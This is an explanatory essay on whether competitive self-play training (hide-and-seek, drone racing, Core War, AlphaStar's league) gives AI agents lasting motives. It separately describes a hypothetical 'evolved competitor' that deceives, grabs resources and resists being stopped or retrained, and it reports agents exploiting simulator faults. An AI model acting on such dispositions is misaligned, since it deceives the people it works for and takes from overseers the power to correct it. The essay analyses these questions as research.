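# What competitive self-play selects for in AI agents

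## Self-play, autocurricula and dispositions

Self-play trains an AI agent by having it play repeatedly against current or past copies of itself. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned partly this way in the 1950s, and self-play has since produced programs that match or beat the best human players at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and several video games. The method is attractive because a copy of the agent is never a hopelessly weak or strong opponent, and it improves whenever the agent does, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder tasks. Larger schemes replace the single copy with a population of rivals.

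In most of these games, one agent gains what another loses. An agent that has spent many human lifetimes beating others may have learned to exploit their weaknesses, seize resources and mislead. Under some conditions, it may have learned to cooperate. A general AI trained this way might carry such habits into its dealings with people, and so resemble an evolved competitor more than an assistant. Whether it would depends on exactly what the training strengthens.

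### Learning from reward, and from a copy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error: it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things turned out. The rule it uses to choose actions from its observations is called its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make actions with better results more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. The sum doesn't depend on how the agent earned its rewards, so a move that wins by exploiting an opponent's blind spot adds as much as a brilliant winning move.

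Rock-paper-scissors shows how much an agent's learning depends on its opponent. The agent's policy is three probabilities, one for each move, and its reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose it faces a fixed opponent who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper averages 0.25 a round (½ from beating rock, less ¼ from losing to scissors), rock averages 0, and scissors averages −0.25. After enough rounds the agent always plays paper and stops improving, because no other policy scores higher against this opponent.

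Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent that has learned to play paper now plays against a copy of itself. The copy also plays paper, so scissors wins. Once both have switched to scissors, rock wins, and once both play rock, paper wins again. Each new policy stops winning when the copy adopts it too. The only policy that avoids this cycle is to play each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can beat it on average, and two players who both use it have no reason to change. Game theorists call such a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other.

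Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to confess. In the version Zhang and colleagues give, each suspect serves two years if neither confesses and seven if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does (one instead of two, or seven instead of eight), so two suspects who reason this way each serve seven years when they could have served two.

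A small change in the reward makes this worse. Suppose the designer rewards relative payoff, an agent's score minus its rival's, instead of the agent's own score. Two years each and seven years each now both give a payoff of zero, and an agent gains only by going free early while the other suspect stays in prison. Relative payoff turns any two-player game into a zero-sum game, including games in which both players could have done well. Self-play determines only who the opponent is, so which strategies succeed depends on the game's payoffs, and copies can play a prisoner's dilemma as easily as chess.

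### Rivals as a source of problems

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at Google's DeepMind (2019) gave a reason for training agents with rivals, and much later work builds on it. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. If that is right, an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, and somebody has to build those environments, which is similar to designing video games and about as laborious. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

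Their example is a person alone with a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 lines, who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who answers each black stone with a white one barely changes the rules, but it makes the game difficult enough that people have played it, as Go, for millennia.

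Leibo and colleagues generalise from this, defining a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges, and an autocurriculum is one that the learners create for one another, with no designer setting the tasks. An agent in such a setting must simultaneously learn which strategy to choose and how to carry it out through elementary actions such as steps and turns. When a rival changes strategy, the agent's old way of carrying out its own may stop working, which can push it out of a mediocre solution it would otherwise have kept. In the best-known demonstration, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to barricade themselves behind boxes without any reward for touching them.

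Leibo and colleagues call a challenge exogenous when it comes from outside the learner, typically from a rival. One player changes strategy, the other learns the new best response, and the first has to change again. This process does not guarantee progress. A learner playing rock-paper-scissors cycles through the same strategies forever, and a learner in a more complex game can do the same if it forgets how to counter an old strategy, because that strategy then works again. Designers therefore make an agent play against many varied earlier versions of itself as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues think self-play seems to keep producing new ideas in games as large as Go or chess. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from self-play, rediscovered several of the patterns that human experts call joseki and later discarded some of them for new variations. Another method, Malthusian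 reinforcement learning, also lets the number of players vary. A successful subpopulation grows and crowds its limited resources, which makes its own environment more difficult.

Endogenous challenges arise within a group when its members' interests conflict with the group's. In a shared fishery, for example, each crew keeps the whole benefit of an extra catch but bears only a fraction of the depletion, so every crew overfishes, and no crew can save the stock by holding back alone. A group can respond with an institution, a system of rules or norms that changes members' incentives, for instance by punishing those who take too much. In simulations of shared resources, some learning agents came to punish over-users. But punishing is a burden on the punisher, and each member would prefer that others did it, which creates a new dilemma. If the group appoints enforcers, someone then has to police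 them. Leibo and colleagues treat this regress as an autocurriculum in its own right, from which agents may learn cooperation and policing rather than the attack and defence they learn from contests between rivals.

A worker bee that lays her own eggs can be described as a competitor to her sisters or as an internal breakdown of the colony, depending on where one draws the boundary. Colonies with less internal conflict do better against other colonies, so rivalry between groups tends to align the interests of the members within each. The same contest can therefore favour aggression between teams and cooperation inside them, which complicates the question of what competition rewards.

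The paper is a manifesto, and its evidence consists of examples from other people's experiments and from biology. Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone supply enough variety. They guess that humans broke out of the cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory, which let one innovation build on another. If their argument is right, it would explain where ability comes from, but it doesn't cover what goals an agent trained among rivals would develop.

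### The biological precedent

Dawkins and Krebs described this pattern in biology in 1979, in *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in a predator changes the selection pressure on its prey, the prey evolves a counter-adaptation, and if this continues in both directions the result may be a runaway escalation. Under what they call the life-dinner principle, the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. For example, rabbits may out-evolve foxes because a rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. The escalation need not continue forever. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. The two may also settle into an arrangement that benefits both, as flowers and bees did, or the race may cycle indefinitely. Dawkins and Krebs added that they did not wish to attribute all, or even most,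 evolutionary change to arms races.

Three years earlier, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had described a contest of this sort within the social group. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), he was puzzled that apes reason impressively in the laboratory when their daily life seems to demand little reasoning. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying their elders, and the gorillas he watched for two months did little but eat, sleep and play. Humphrey proposed that the hard problems come from other animals. A social primate benefits both from preserving the group and from outmanoeuvring its other members, and it has to calculate against companions who are calculating too. If the ability to outwit them brings more offspring, it spreads, the average opponent gets cleverer, and the next generation needs more of the same ability. Humphrey called this a ratchet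 and expected it to stop only where settling a social dispute took more time than the animals could spare.

Humphrey's theory also covers sympathy, which readers who cite it for the ruthless side of intelligence tend to leave out. He observed that a good chess player plays only to win, whereas social animals are less selfish because sympathy leads them to partly adopt each other's goals. He thought that sympathy was probably adaptive too. He also suggested that people apply habits of thought formed in social life where they don't belong. For example, a gambler who keeps betting on red because red has kept losing treats the roulette wheel like a person who might eventually give in. If Humphrey is right, selection in one setting can leave a lasting habit that shows up in another, but the habit in his examples is bargaining, which is quite different from conquest. He admitted that the evidence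 was largely anecdotal. Wolves seemed less intelligent than their complex social lives would predict, orang-utans seemed more intelligent than their simpler ones would, and there was no agreed measure of either intelligence or social complexity.

### What "selects for" can mean

People who say that competitive training selects for deception or greed may mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement about self-play comes from switching between these meanings. Poker is a convenient example because players cannot see each other's cards and must account for bluffs.

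On the weakest reading, bluffing is a winning tactic. Policies that bluff at the right moments win more chips, so training reinforces them. A record of play is enough to establish this, because it is a claim about the game and its payoffs. The bluffing might be only a tendency to raise with certain bad hands.

A stronger claim is that the agent has acquired a skill. For example, it can now estimate what another player believes and act to make that belief false, and it could do the same in a negotiation if the situation called for it. To show this, an experimenter has to test the agent on an unfamiliar task that needs the same ability. Winning at poker is not enough evidence, since an agent can win with responses that are useless outside poker.

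The strongest claim is that the agent has a lasting motive to mislead others and keeps misleading them outside the game, where nobody rewards or asks it to do so. Such a motive is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. People who worry about AI trained by competition fear such a disposition, and an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the motives that competition might produce depends on this claim. It is also the hardest claim to find evidence for. Many game-playing programs cannot provide any because they cannot act outside the game. A network that outputs only Go moves, for example, cannot show whether it would be greedy for anything other than territory. When an agent can act more widely, the test must differ enough from the training game that the agent is not simply playing another round. Falsifying a report to its own user would be stronger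 evidence than bluffing in a second card game.

None of these claims implies the next. An agent can win with a tactic without having any general skill, and it can have a skill without a motive to use it. The following sections specify whether each experiment provides evidence about tactics, skills or motives.

### Two profiles

Here, an "evolved competitor" is an agent whose lasting motives come from having outdone rivals in training. An "assistant" is an agent trained to do what people ask of it and to accept their correction. Both terms are loose without observable criteria, so we distinguish them by four differences an observer would see.

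| Mark | Evolved competitor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of other agents | Looks for their weaknesses and profits from them, even where its task does not require it | Respects their interests, and competes only when its instructions call for a contest |
| Honesty | Tells the truth when the truth pays | Tells the truth even when a false report would score better |
| Appetite for resources | Takes more money, computing power or territory than the task needs, or keeps them from others | Takes what the task needs |
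| Acceptance of correction | Evades or resists people who try to stop, overrule or retrain it | Lets people stop, overrule or retrain it |

All four marks describe conduct outside the training game. An assistant that plays ruthless chess because its user wants a hard game is still an assistant, and a competitor may cooperate for years while it benefits from cooperating. Real agents may also show some marks but not others, so one mark is not enough to infer all four.

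Competitive games put constant pressure on how an agent treats others and often on how it handles resources. They put pressure on honesty only when players can hide something. A Go program never meets anyone with the authority to interrupt it, so its training neither rewards nor punishes obeying such a person.

### The standing of the route in 2026

Language models reached generality first. The widely used systems of 2026 learned from a vast body of human writing before they learned from rewards, and much of their conduct comes from human examples and preferences. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that a new generation of agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience, and both have since started companies to build such agents. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London.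 Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that three of its new hires had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that mastered the strategy game StarCraft II. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation", with an agent learning only from the consequences of its actions in a world built to teach it. This is an investor's description of an aim, and such a world need not contain rivals, though Silver's best-known successes came from self-play. Richard Sutton cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, but the two are wary of simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports their view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent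 must keep learning as it acts. Google researchers have meanwhile revived the idea that agents can gain abilities through interaction with one another. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model, in which case agents would have to deal with one another in use, whether or not they had trained with other agents.

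## Hide-and-seek: strategies that nobody rewarded

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment makes it possible to follow an autocurriculum one strategy at a time. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had simulated agents play hide-and-seek against each other several hundred million times. They rewarded the agents only for hiding and finding, not for using the objects around them. The agents nevertheless learned to build shelters, climb into them over ramps, and lock equipment away from the other team. Because the reward was so simple, it is fairly easy to tell which behavior the designers asked for and which came from the competition.

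### The rules

One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated arena with fixed walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. At each step, every hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward, so the contest between the teams is zero-sum, while teammates always receive the same reward. During the first 40% of the episode (96 steps), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. A hider can earn at most 144 points over the remaining 144 steps.

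The reward has one other term, a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, explains why. Early versions of the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a piece of wall and run away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. In response, the researchers added outer walls and the penalty.

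An agent can move, grab and drag objects, or lock them in place. Only the team that locked a box or ramp can unlock it. Otherwise, a seeker could undo any barricade by unlocking it. The designers let a team take exclusive control of an object this way, but gave no points for doing so.

The agents trained by self-play. Each acted on its own observations, which excluded objects behind it or out of its line of sight.

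### Six phases

The agents started out moving at random. In the first phase, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. Running is a poor defence in a closed arena, because a hider has to stay out of sight for all 144 scoring steps and a competent seeker follows it. The hiders needed something to block the seekers' view without constant running.

In the second phase, which began after about 25 million episodes, the hiders used the preparation time to push boxes together or against the walls and lock them in place, making a closed shelter. Speed no longer helped the seekers, because they couldn't see the hiders or get into the shelter. Until then, the seekers had little reason to use ramps, because chasing worked well enough.

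The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to respond. A seeker has to drag a ramp to the shelter, line it up with a wall, climb it and drop inside, and most of these steps earn no reward by themselves. Once the seekers could do this reliably, the hiders needed more than a well-built shelter, because they also had to deal with objects outside it, such as ramps.

Ramp defence, the fourth phase, took only about 10 million more episodes. Before building their shelter, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there. The seekers could no longer bring a ramp to the shelter, and the researchers thought the progression had ended.

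After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to get into the shelter again. They moved a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode it across the arena to the shelter. Baker and colleagues called this box surfing. A quirk of the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is not standing on the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it carries the box with it. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the work that the researchers had not known their environment supported some of these strategies. Because the seekers could now ride any unlocked box, the hiders in the sixth phase locked all the boxes as well as the ramps before taking shelter.

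The contest determined the order of the phases. Ramps are useless to seekers until hiders build shelters, and locking ramps away wastes the hiders' preparation time until seekers start using them. Each new strategy presented the other team with what Leibo and colleagues call an exogenous challenge. The long gaps between phases also show that little of this came from foresight. The hiders locked up ramps for some 270 million episodes without treating boxes as a threat.

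### Locking objects away from the other team

Ramp defence is a clear case of denying resources to rivals. The hiders use scarce preparation time to move the ramps, and the only benefit is that the seekers cannot use them. Locking every box is more extreme, because it includes boxes that the hiders do not need for their shelter.

The reward has no term for ramps, boxes or locks. Hoarding the ramps keeps them out of the seekers' reach, so fewer seekers get into the shelter and the hiders score more points by staying out of sight for more steps. Training therefore strengthens even actions taken during the preparation phase, when the score is always zero. A designer would have had no reason to expect hoarding from the reward alone, but might have expected it from the whole game, which contained a useful object, a rival who could use it and a way to keep it from that rival.

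In other versions of the game, the hiders achieved the same result in different ways. In a smaller arena, where they start in a room in one corner, they learned to pull the ramp inside. In another run, they pushed ramps into the corner of the arena at an angle that made the simulator let the ramps pass through the wall. Dharna and colleagues count this among the many cases of agents exploiting faults in their environment. When Baker and colleagues gave the hiders food to protect, the hiders went further and trapped the seekers in a corner.

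The evidence supports only the weakest of the three readings of "selects for" in the previous section, that denying things to opponents is a winning tactic in this game. It doesn't show that the hiders acquired a general urge to do so. Each variant trained its own agents for many episodes in which denial helped hiders win, so the variety of methods is evidence about the game and only a poor guide to what any one agent would do in a new situation. The main run even provides slight evidence against a general urge. Hiders with such an urge might have locked the spare boxes as soon as they had mastered locking ramps, but they did so only when seekers began to surf on them. This evidence is weak because locking boxes takes time, so agents with the urge might also have left them alone.

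A test for a motive would have to remove the benefit of locking the ramps. An experimenter could put trained hiders in an arena with ramps but no seekers, or with seekers that cannot climb, and see whether the hiders still lock the ramps. Even if they did, the locking might be a leftover routine triggered by the sight of a ramp. Stronger evidence would be an agent that found an unfamiliar way to keep an unfamiliar object from another agent, in a task where doing so gained it nothing. Baker and colleagues did not run such a test, and did not need one to answer their research question.

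### What the training depended on

The phases did not appear in every configuration. They depended partly on batch size, the amount of play the training algorithm uses for each adjustment to the network. A larger batch gives a more reliable signal. OpenAI reported that agents with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 did not reach ramp defence in their allotted episodes. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches greatly reduced training time but barely changed the number of episodes needed. With the default batch of 64,000, the agents took about 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the sum of the rounded timings above.

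Competition alone was not enough to take the agents through all the phases, as Leibo and colleagues had suspected. The game also had to vary. In the standard version, the number of agents and boxes and the layout of the walls change from one episode to the next. When Baker and colleagues reduced this randomness, the agents got through fewer phases, probably because a team in a fixed arena can succeed with a memorised routine and has less need for general methods such as closing whatever gap there is.

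To test whether agents would learn to use the objects simply by exploring, without any rivals, OpenAI trained other agents on curiosity alone. These agents counted the situations they had been in and earned reward for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of boxes, the agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose. When it covered everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they interacted with the boxes even less meaningfully, because there were many easier ways to reach a new situation. OpenAI concluded that competition between agents is the more scalable way to produce skills that people would recognise as useful. The comparison relied largely on watching what the agents did, and a curious agent has no reason to build a shelter. Still, it shows that the objects and the physics were not enough to produce the building.

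### Five tests of transfer

Scores are a poor measure of progress when both teams are improving. If hiders and seekers improve at the same rate, their scores stay the same, as they would if neither had learned anything. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed testing the agents on separate tasks, as in an intelligence test. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five tasks and compared them with agents pretrained on curiosity and agents that started from scratch.

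| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in one place, watch boxes disappear to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it, and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
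| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final performance, reached slightly more slowly |

The last row is the most surprising, because agents that had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes had no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder. OpenAI wrote that they had a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely, but that a small amount of further training was not enough for them to use it in other contexts.

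Baker and colleagues believe the weak results arose because the network's skills are entangled, so further training cannot easily pick out one and put it to a new use. The routine for placing a box might, for example, be tied to the preparation phase and the approach of seekers. They conjecture that the three better results came from reusing features, meaning the network's ways of representing where things are, and that doing better on the other two would have required reusing whole skills, which is much harder. OpenAI expected skills to generalise better once agents had to use them in more varied environments.

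These results are evidence against the second reading of "selects for", the acquisition of a general skill, at least for agents trained in one small world. They are not direct evidence about motives, because none of the five tasks includes a rival for an agent to obstruct. A later section discusses what weak transfer implies for the larger worry.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also says that the game's space of strategies is bounded and that agents would probably not get past the six phases without substantial changes to the environment. Once every movable object is locked, the seekers have little left to try.

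### Arms races in richer worlds

Researchers have since changed the environment in several ways. The closest successor in its use of objects is *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which two teams of robot cars race to build a two-storey structure from blocks and folding ramps, with one block too few for both to finish. The researchers trained the teams in simulation, pausing whichever was ahead until the other had learned to counter its strategy. Cars learned to enter the rival team's area and place a block where it obstructed building, and physical robots did this too. A car also learned to take a block from the rival's structure and use it to finish its own team's. The paper calls this "stealing", though the game has no rule of ownership. This behaviour is less surprising than ramp defence, because the reward is for building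 and a team can hardly win without depriving the other of material. In hide-and-seek, the reward depended only on who could see whom. A later section covers experiments that vary the degree of scarcity.

Physical robots have also developed short sequences of strategy and counter-strategy at football. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), a four-legged attacker learned to bounce the ball off a side wall into the goal after three rounds of training. The defender learned to move early and intercept the rebound.

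A drone-racing experiment measured more carefully what a rival contributes. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of small drones in simulation. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and violent manoeuvres. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although none of these earned points directly. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its pursuer outward into the frame. The opponent did make a difference, since a drone trained on the same reward without one never completed a three-lap run of the harder obstacle course in simulation.

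These drones transferred to the real world better than the hide-and-seek agents transferred to new tasks. The usual method trains a drone alone and rewards it continuously for progress towards the next gate. Drones trained that way differed in average speed between simulation and reality by 0.76 metres per second, while the competitive drones differed by 0.43, a gap 44.7% smaller. Competition alone cannot be credited with the smaller gap, because the two methods also differ in reward, and the figure rests on a handful of races. The transfer was also easier, since the drones flew the same race with real air and motors, whereas Baker and colleagues gave their agents different tasks. The competitive policy crashed in all three real races against an erratic opponent unlike any it had trained with, twice when it had a clear lead.

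Pasumarti and colleagues also observed that when the opponent had crashed, their drone slowed from a top speed of 9.9 metres per second to 8.7 and took a safer line. With no one left to beat, it could collect the remaining rewards without rushing. Its aggression depended on having a rival in the race, as one would expect of a tactic.

None of these experiments shows whether a long arms race makes agents better in general or only better against each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share a virtual computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and altered the programs, and a selection procedure kept the successful ones. In each round, the new program had to defeat all the previous winners. Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists.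 Each beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs, although together they beat or drew with 283. As the rounds went on, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had never met. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, which suggests that winning strategies depend more on the game than on the accidents of a particular run. The improvement against new opponents shows generality only within Core War.

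A team at MirroS has returned to hide-and-seek with agents driven by a pretrained model. In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker see the arena only as generated video from their own viewpoint and act by writing short programs. Their networks do not change between games. Instead, after each round of five games, each side reviews its failures and adds written lessons to a file that it consults in later rounds. The hider was building shelters with movable panels within 20 games, and the seeker was using a ramp to cross walls within 50. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games. The team warns against treating this as a measure of relative efficiency, since the older agents began with random networks and had to discover what a ramp does. A model trained on text from the web already has that knowledge, and its training text may well have included accounts of the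 2019 experiment. Competition gave the new agents opportunities to practise, but much of their strategy came from what people had written.

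## StarCraft league training: agents built to find weaknesses

The hide-and-seek agents advanced because each strategy built on earlier ones. Hiders that learned to lock up ramps still knew how to build shelters. In other games, agents can lose old skills as they learn new ones. However long it trains, the rock-paper-scissors agent that kept cycling through its three moves always loses to a move it once knew how to beat. League training fixes this by keeping old opponents in play and adding exploiters, agents whose only task is to find and use other agents' weaknesses. The best-known agent trained this way is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program.

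### Transitive and cyclic strength

Strength is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Each player can then have a single rating, and the player with the higher rating wins. Strength is cyclic when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, write f(a, b) for the result when strategy a meets strategy b, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In rock-paper-scissors, f(rock, scissors) = f(scissors, paper) = f(paper, rock) = 1. No set of ratings fits these results, because rock would have to be rated higher than scissors, scissors higher than paper, and paper higher than rock. In a purely cyclic game, as *A-PSRO* (2023) defines it, every strategy averages zero against the others, so doing better against one opponent always means doing worse against another.

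Most real games combine transitive strength with cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues picture such a game as a spinning top. Its height represents transitive strength, and its width at each height represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) points out that self-play relies on transitivity, the assumption that a version trained to beat the one before will also beat all the older ones. This assumption often fails in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as poker and StarCraft. In StarCraft, an early attack tends to beat a player who has put everything into economic growth, growth tends to beat heavy defences, and defences tend to stop an early attack. A self-play agent could learn these three strategies in turn, beat its predecessor each time, and end up back at the first.

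### Imitation before competition

A StarCraft player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players see only what their own units can see. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that the agent has roughly 10²⁶ options at each step. The basic reward comes only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

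Random experimentation helps little in a game as large as StarCraft. An agent that has mastered ground troops does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it has not yet learned to fly them, so training discourages it from building more. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started by training a network to predict what human players did in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. This imitation network alone ranked above 84% of human players.

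Every agent in the league started from this network, and a penalty discouraged it from straying far from human play. The main agents also earned extra reward in some games for following an opening drawn from a human game. In a simplified test with one map and one type of army, agents trained with all this human data reached a rating of 1,540, on a scale where an opponent that never acts scores zero. Agents trained without any human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence of what competition produces without human examples. If it feints or ambushes, it may be using a human tactic that competition only preserved.

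### Main agents and exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once, four for each of StarCraft's three races, which are armies with different units and buildings. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as an opponent, and by the end there were almost 900 of these copies. The league gives its agents fixed roles, whereas population-based training, the subject of the next section, replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones.

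| Agent | Whom it plays | When it adds a copy | When it returns to the imitation network | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents in 35% of games, all past copies in 50%, and in 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never | Becomes the finished program |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, and also their past copies while it wins fewer than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it adds a copy | Exposes weaknesses of the main agents |
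| League exploiter (6) | All past copies | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four when it adds a copy | Exposes blind spots that the whole league shares |

Suppose a main agent handles long games well but responds badly to a cannon rush, in which the opponent builds gun towers beside the agent's base in the first minutes. A main exploiter can succeed by learning only this rush. Once it wins more than 70% of its games this way against all three main agents, a frozen copy of it joins the league and the exploiter starts over. The main agents play against the copy until they can stop the rush, and they face it again if they later forget how.

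Resetting exploiters to the imitation network keeps them varied by letting them try the whole range of human openings again. Without resets, an exploiter would tend to refine its last trick. Main agents never reset because they have to accumulate defences.

This arrangement works only if an exploiter can catch up with a main agent that has been learning since the start. Otherwise, the main agent can look safe without having been seriously tested. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to rebuild the league with less computing power, giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent, and the problem got worse as training went on.

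### Prioritised fictitious self-play

An older remedy for cycling, fictitious self-play, has the agent play all its past versions equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of these versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. But a long-running league contains many old players that the agent beats almost every time, and games against them teach it little. Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave more games to opponents that the agent finds difficult, a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play. If the agent's win rate against opponent B is w(B), the probability of choosing B is

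P(B) = (1 − w(B))ᵖ / Σ (1 − w(C))ᵖ

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and the power p sets how strongly the choice favours the hardest ones.

If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, and p is 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The agent therefore plays about 1% of its games against the first opponent, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. With p = 1, the shares would be 7%, 36% and 57%.

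The hardest opponent isn't always the best one to train against, because an agent that loses every game learns nothing about how to improve. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore weight opponents by w(1 − w), where w is the agent's probability of winning. This weight is largest for an even match. In the example, it gives shares of 18%, 50% and 32%.

The weighting also changes what counts as a good agent, because it approximates training for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose an agent always beats 99 of its 100 opponents and always loses to the last. If it meets them all equally often, it wins 99% of its games despite having a fatal weakness. Under prioritised play, it spends every game against the opponent that beats it.

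In the simplified tests, agents trained by pure self-play forgot how to beat some of their past versions, and mixing in prioritised play reduced this forgetting. Pure self-play produced a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an equal mixture of self-play and prioritised play. Vinyals and colleagues also recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture, so the pure self-play agent typically had some predecessor that could beat it about half the time or more. Fictitious self-play had a similar lowest win rate to the mixture, at 69%, but reached a rating of only 1,143. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

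### The result and the cost

The finished agents played on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was AlphaStar. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven levels, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professional players 10–0 in December 2018. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls that version preliminary. It played one race on one map, did not have to move a camera to see different parts of the map, and could act more often than the later one. An early prototype with a camera lost a rematch against one of the two professionals.

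Each of the twelve agents in the 2019 league trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. The league used 384 chips in total, equivalent to one chip running for about 46 years. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the chips trained agents that DeepMind never intended to field.

The Battle.net games measured AlphaStar's strength against ordinary opponents, but did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated play, a gap Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. Opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they could not study AlphaStar and return with a plan.

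### What the two roles reward

All the agents receive the same reward for winning, and their roles differ mainly in which opponents they have to beat. A main exploiter has to beat only three particular agents, so it can succeed with a strategy that would lose to everyone else. Games between agents playing Protoss, one of the three races, show how narrow these strategies were. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but that explains only some of the 15,000-fold difference.

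To the extent that the league approaches an equilibrium, it favours a main agent that is hard to exploit over one that studies each opponent for flaws. In rock-paper-scissors, random play is safe but gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock. In richer games, an agent with a sound strategy profits from many of its opponents' mistakes without having to look for them.

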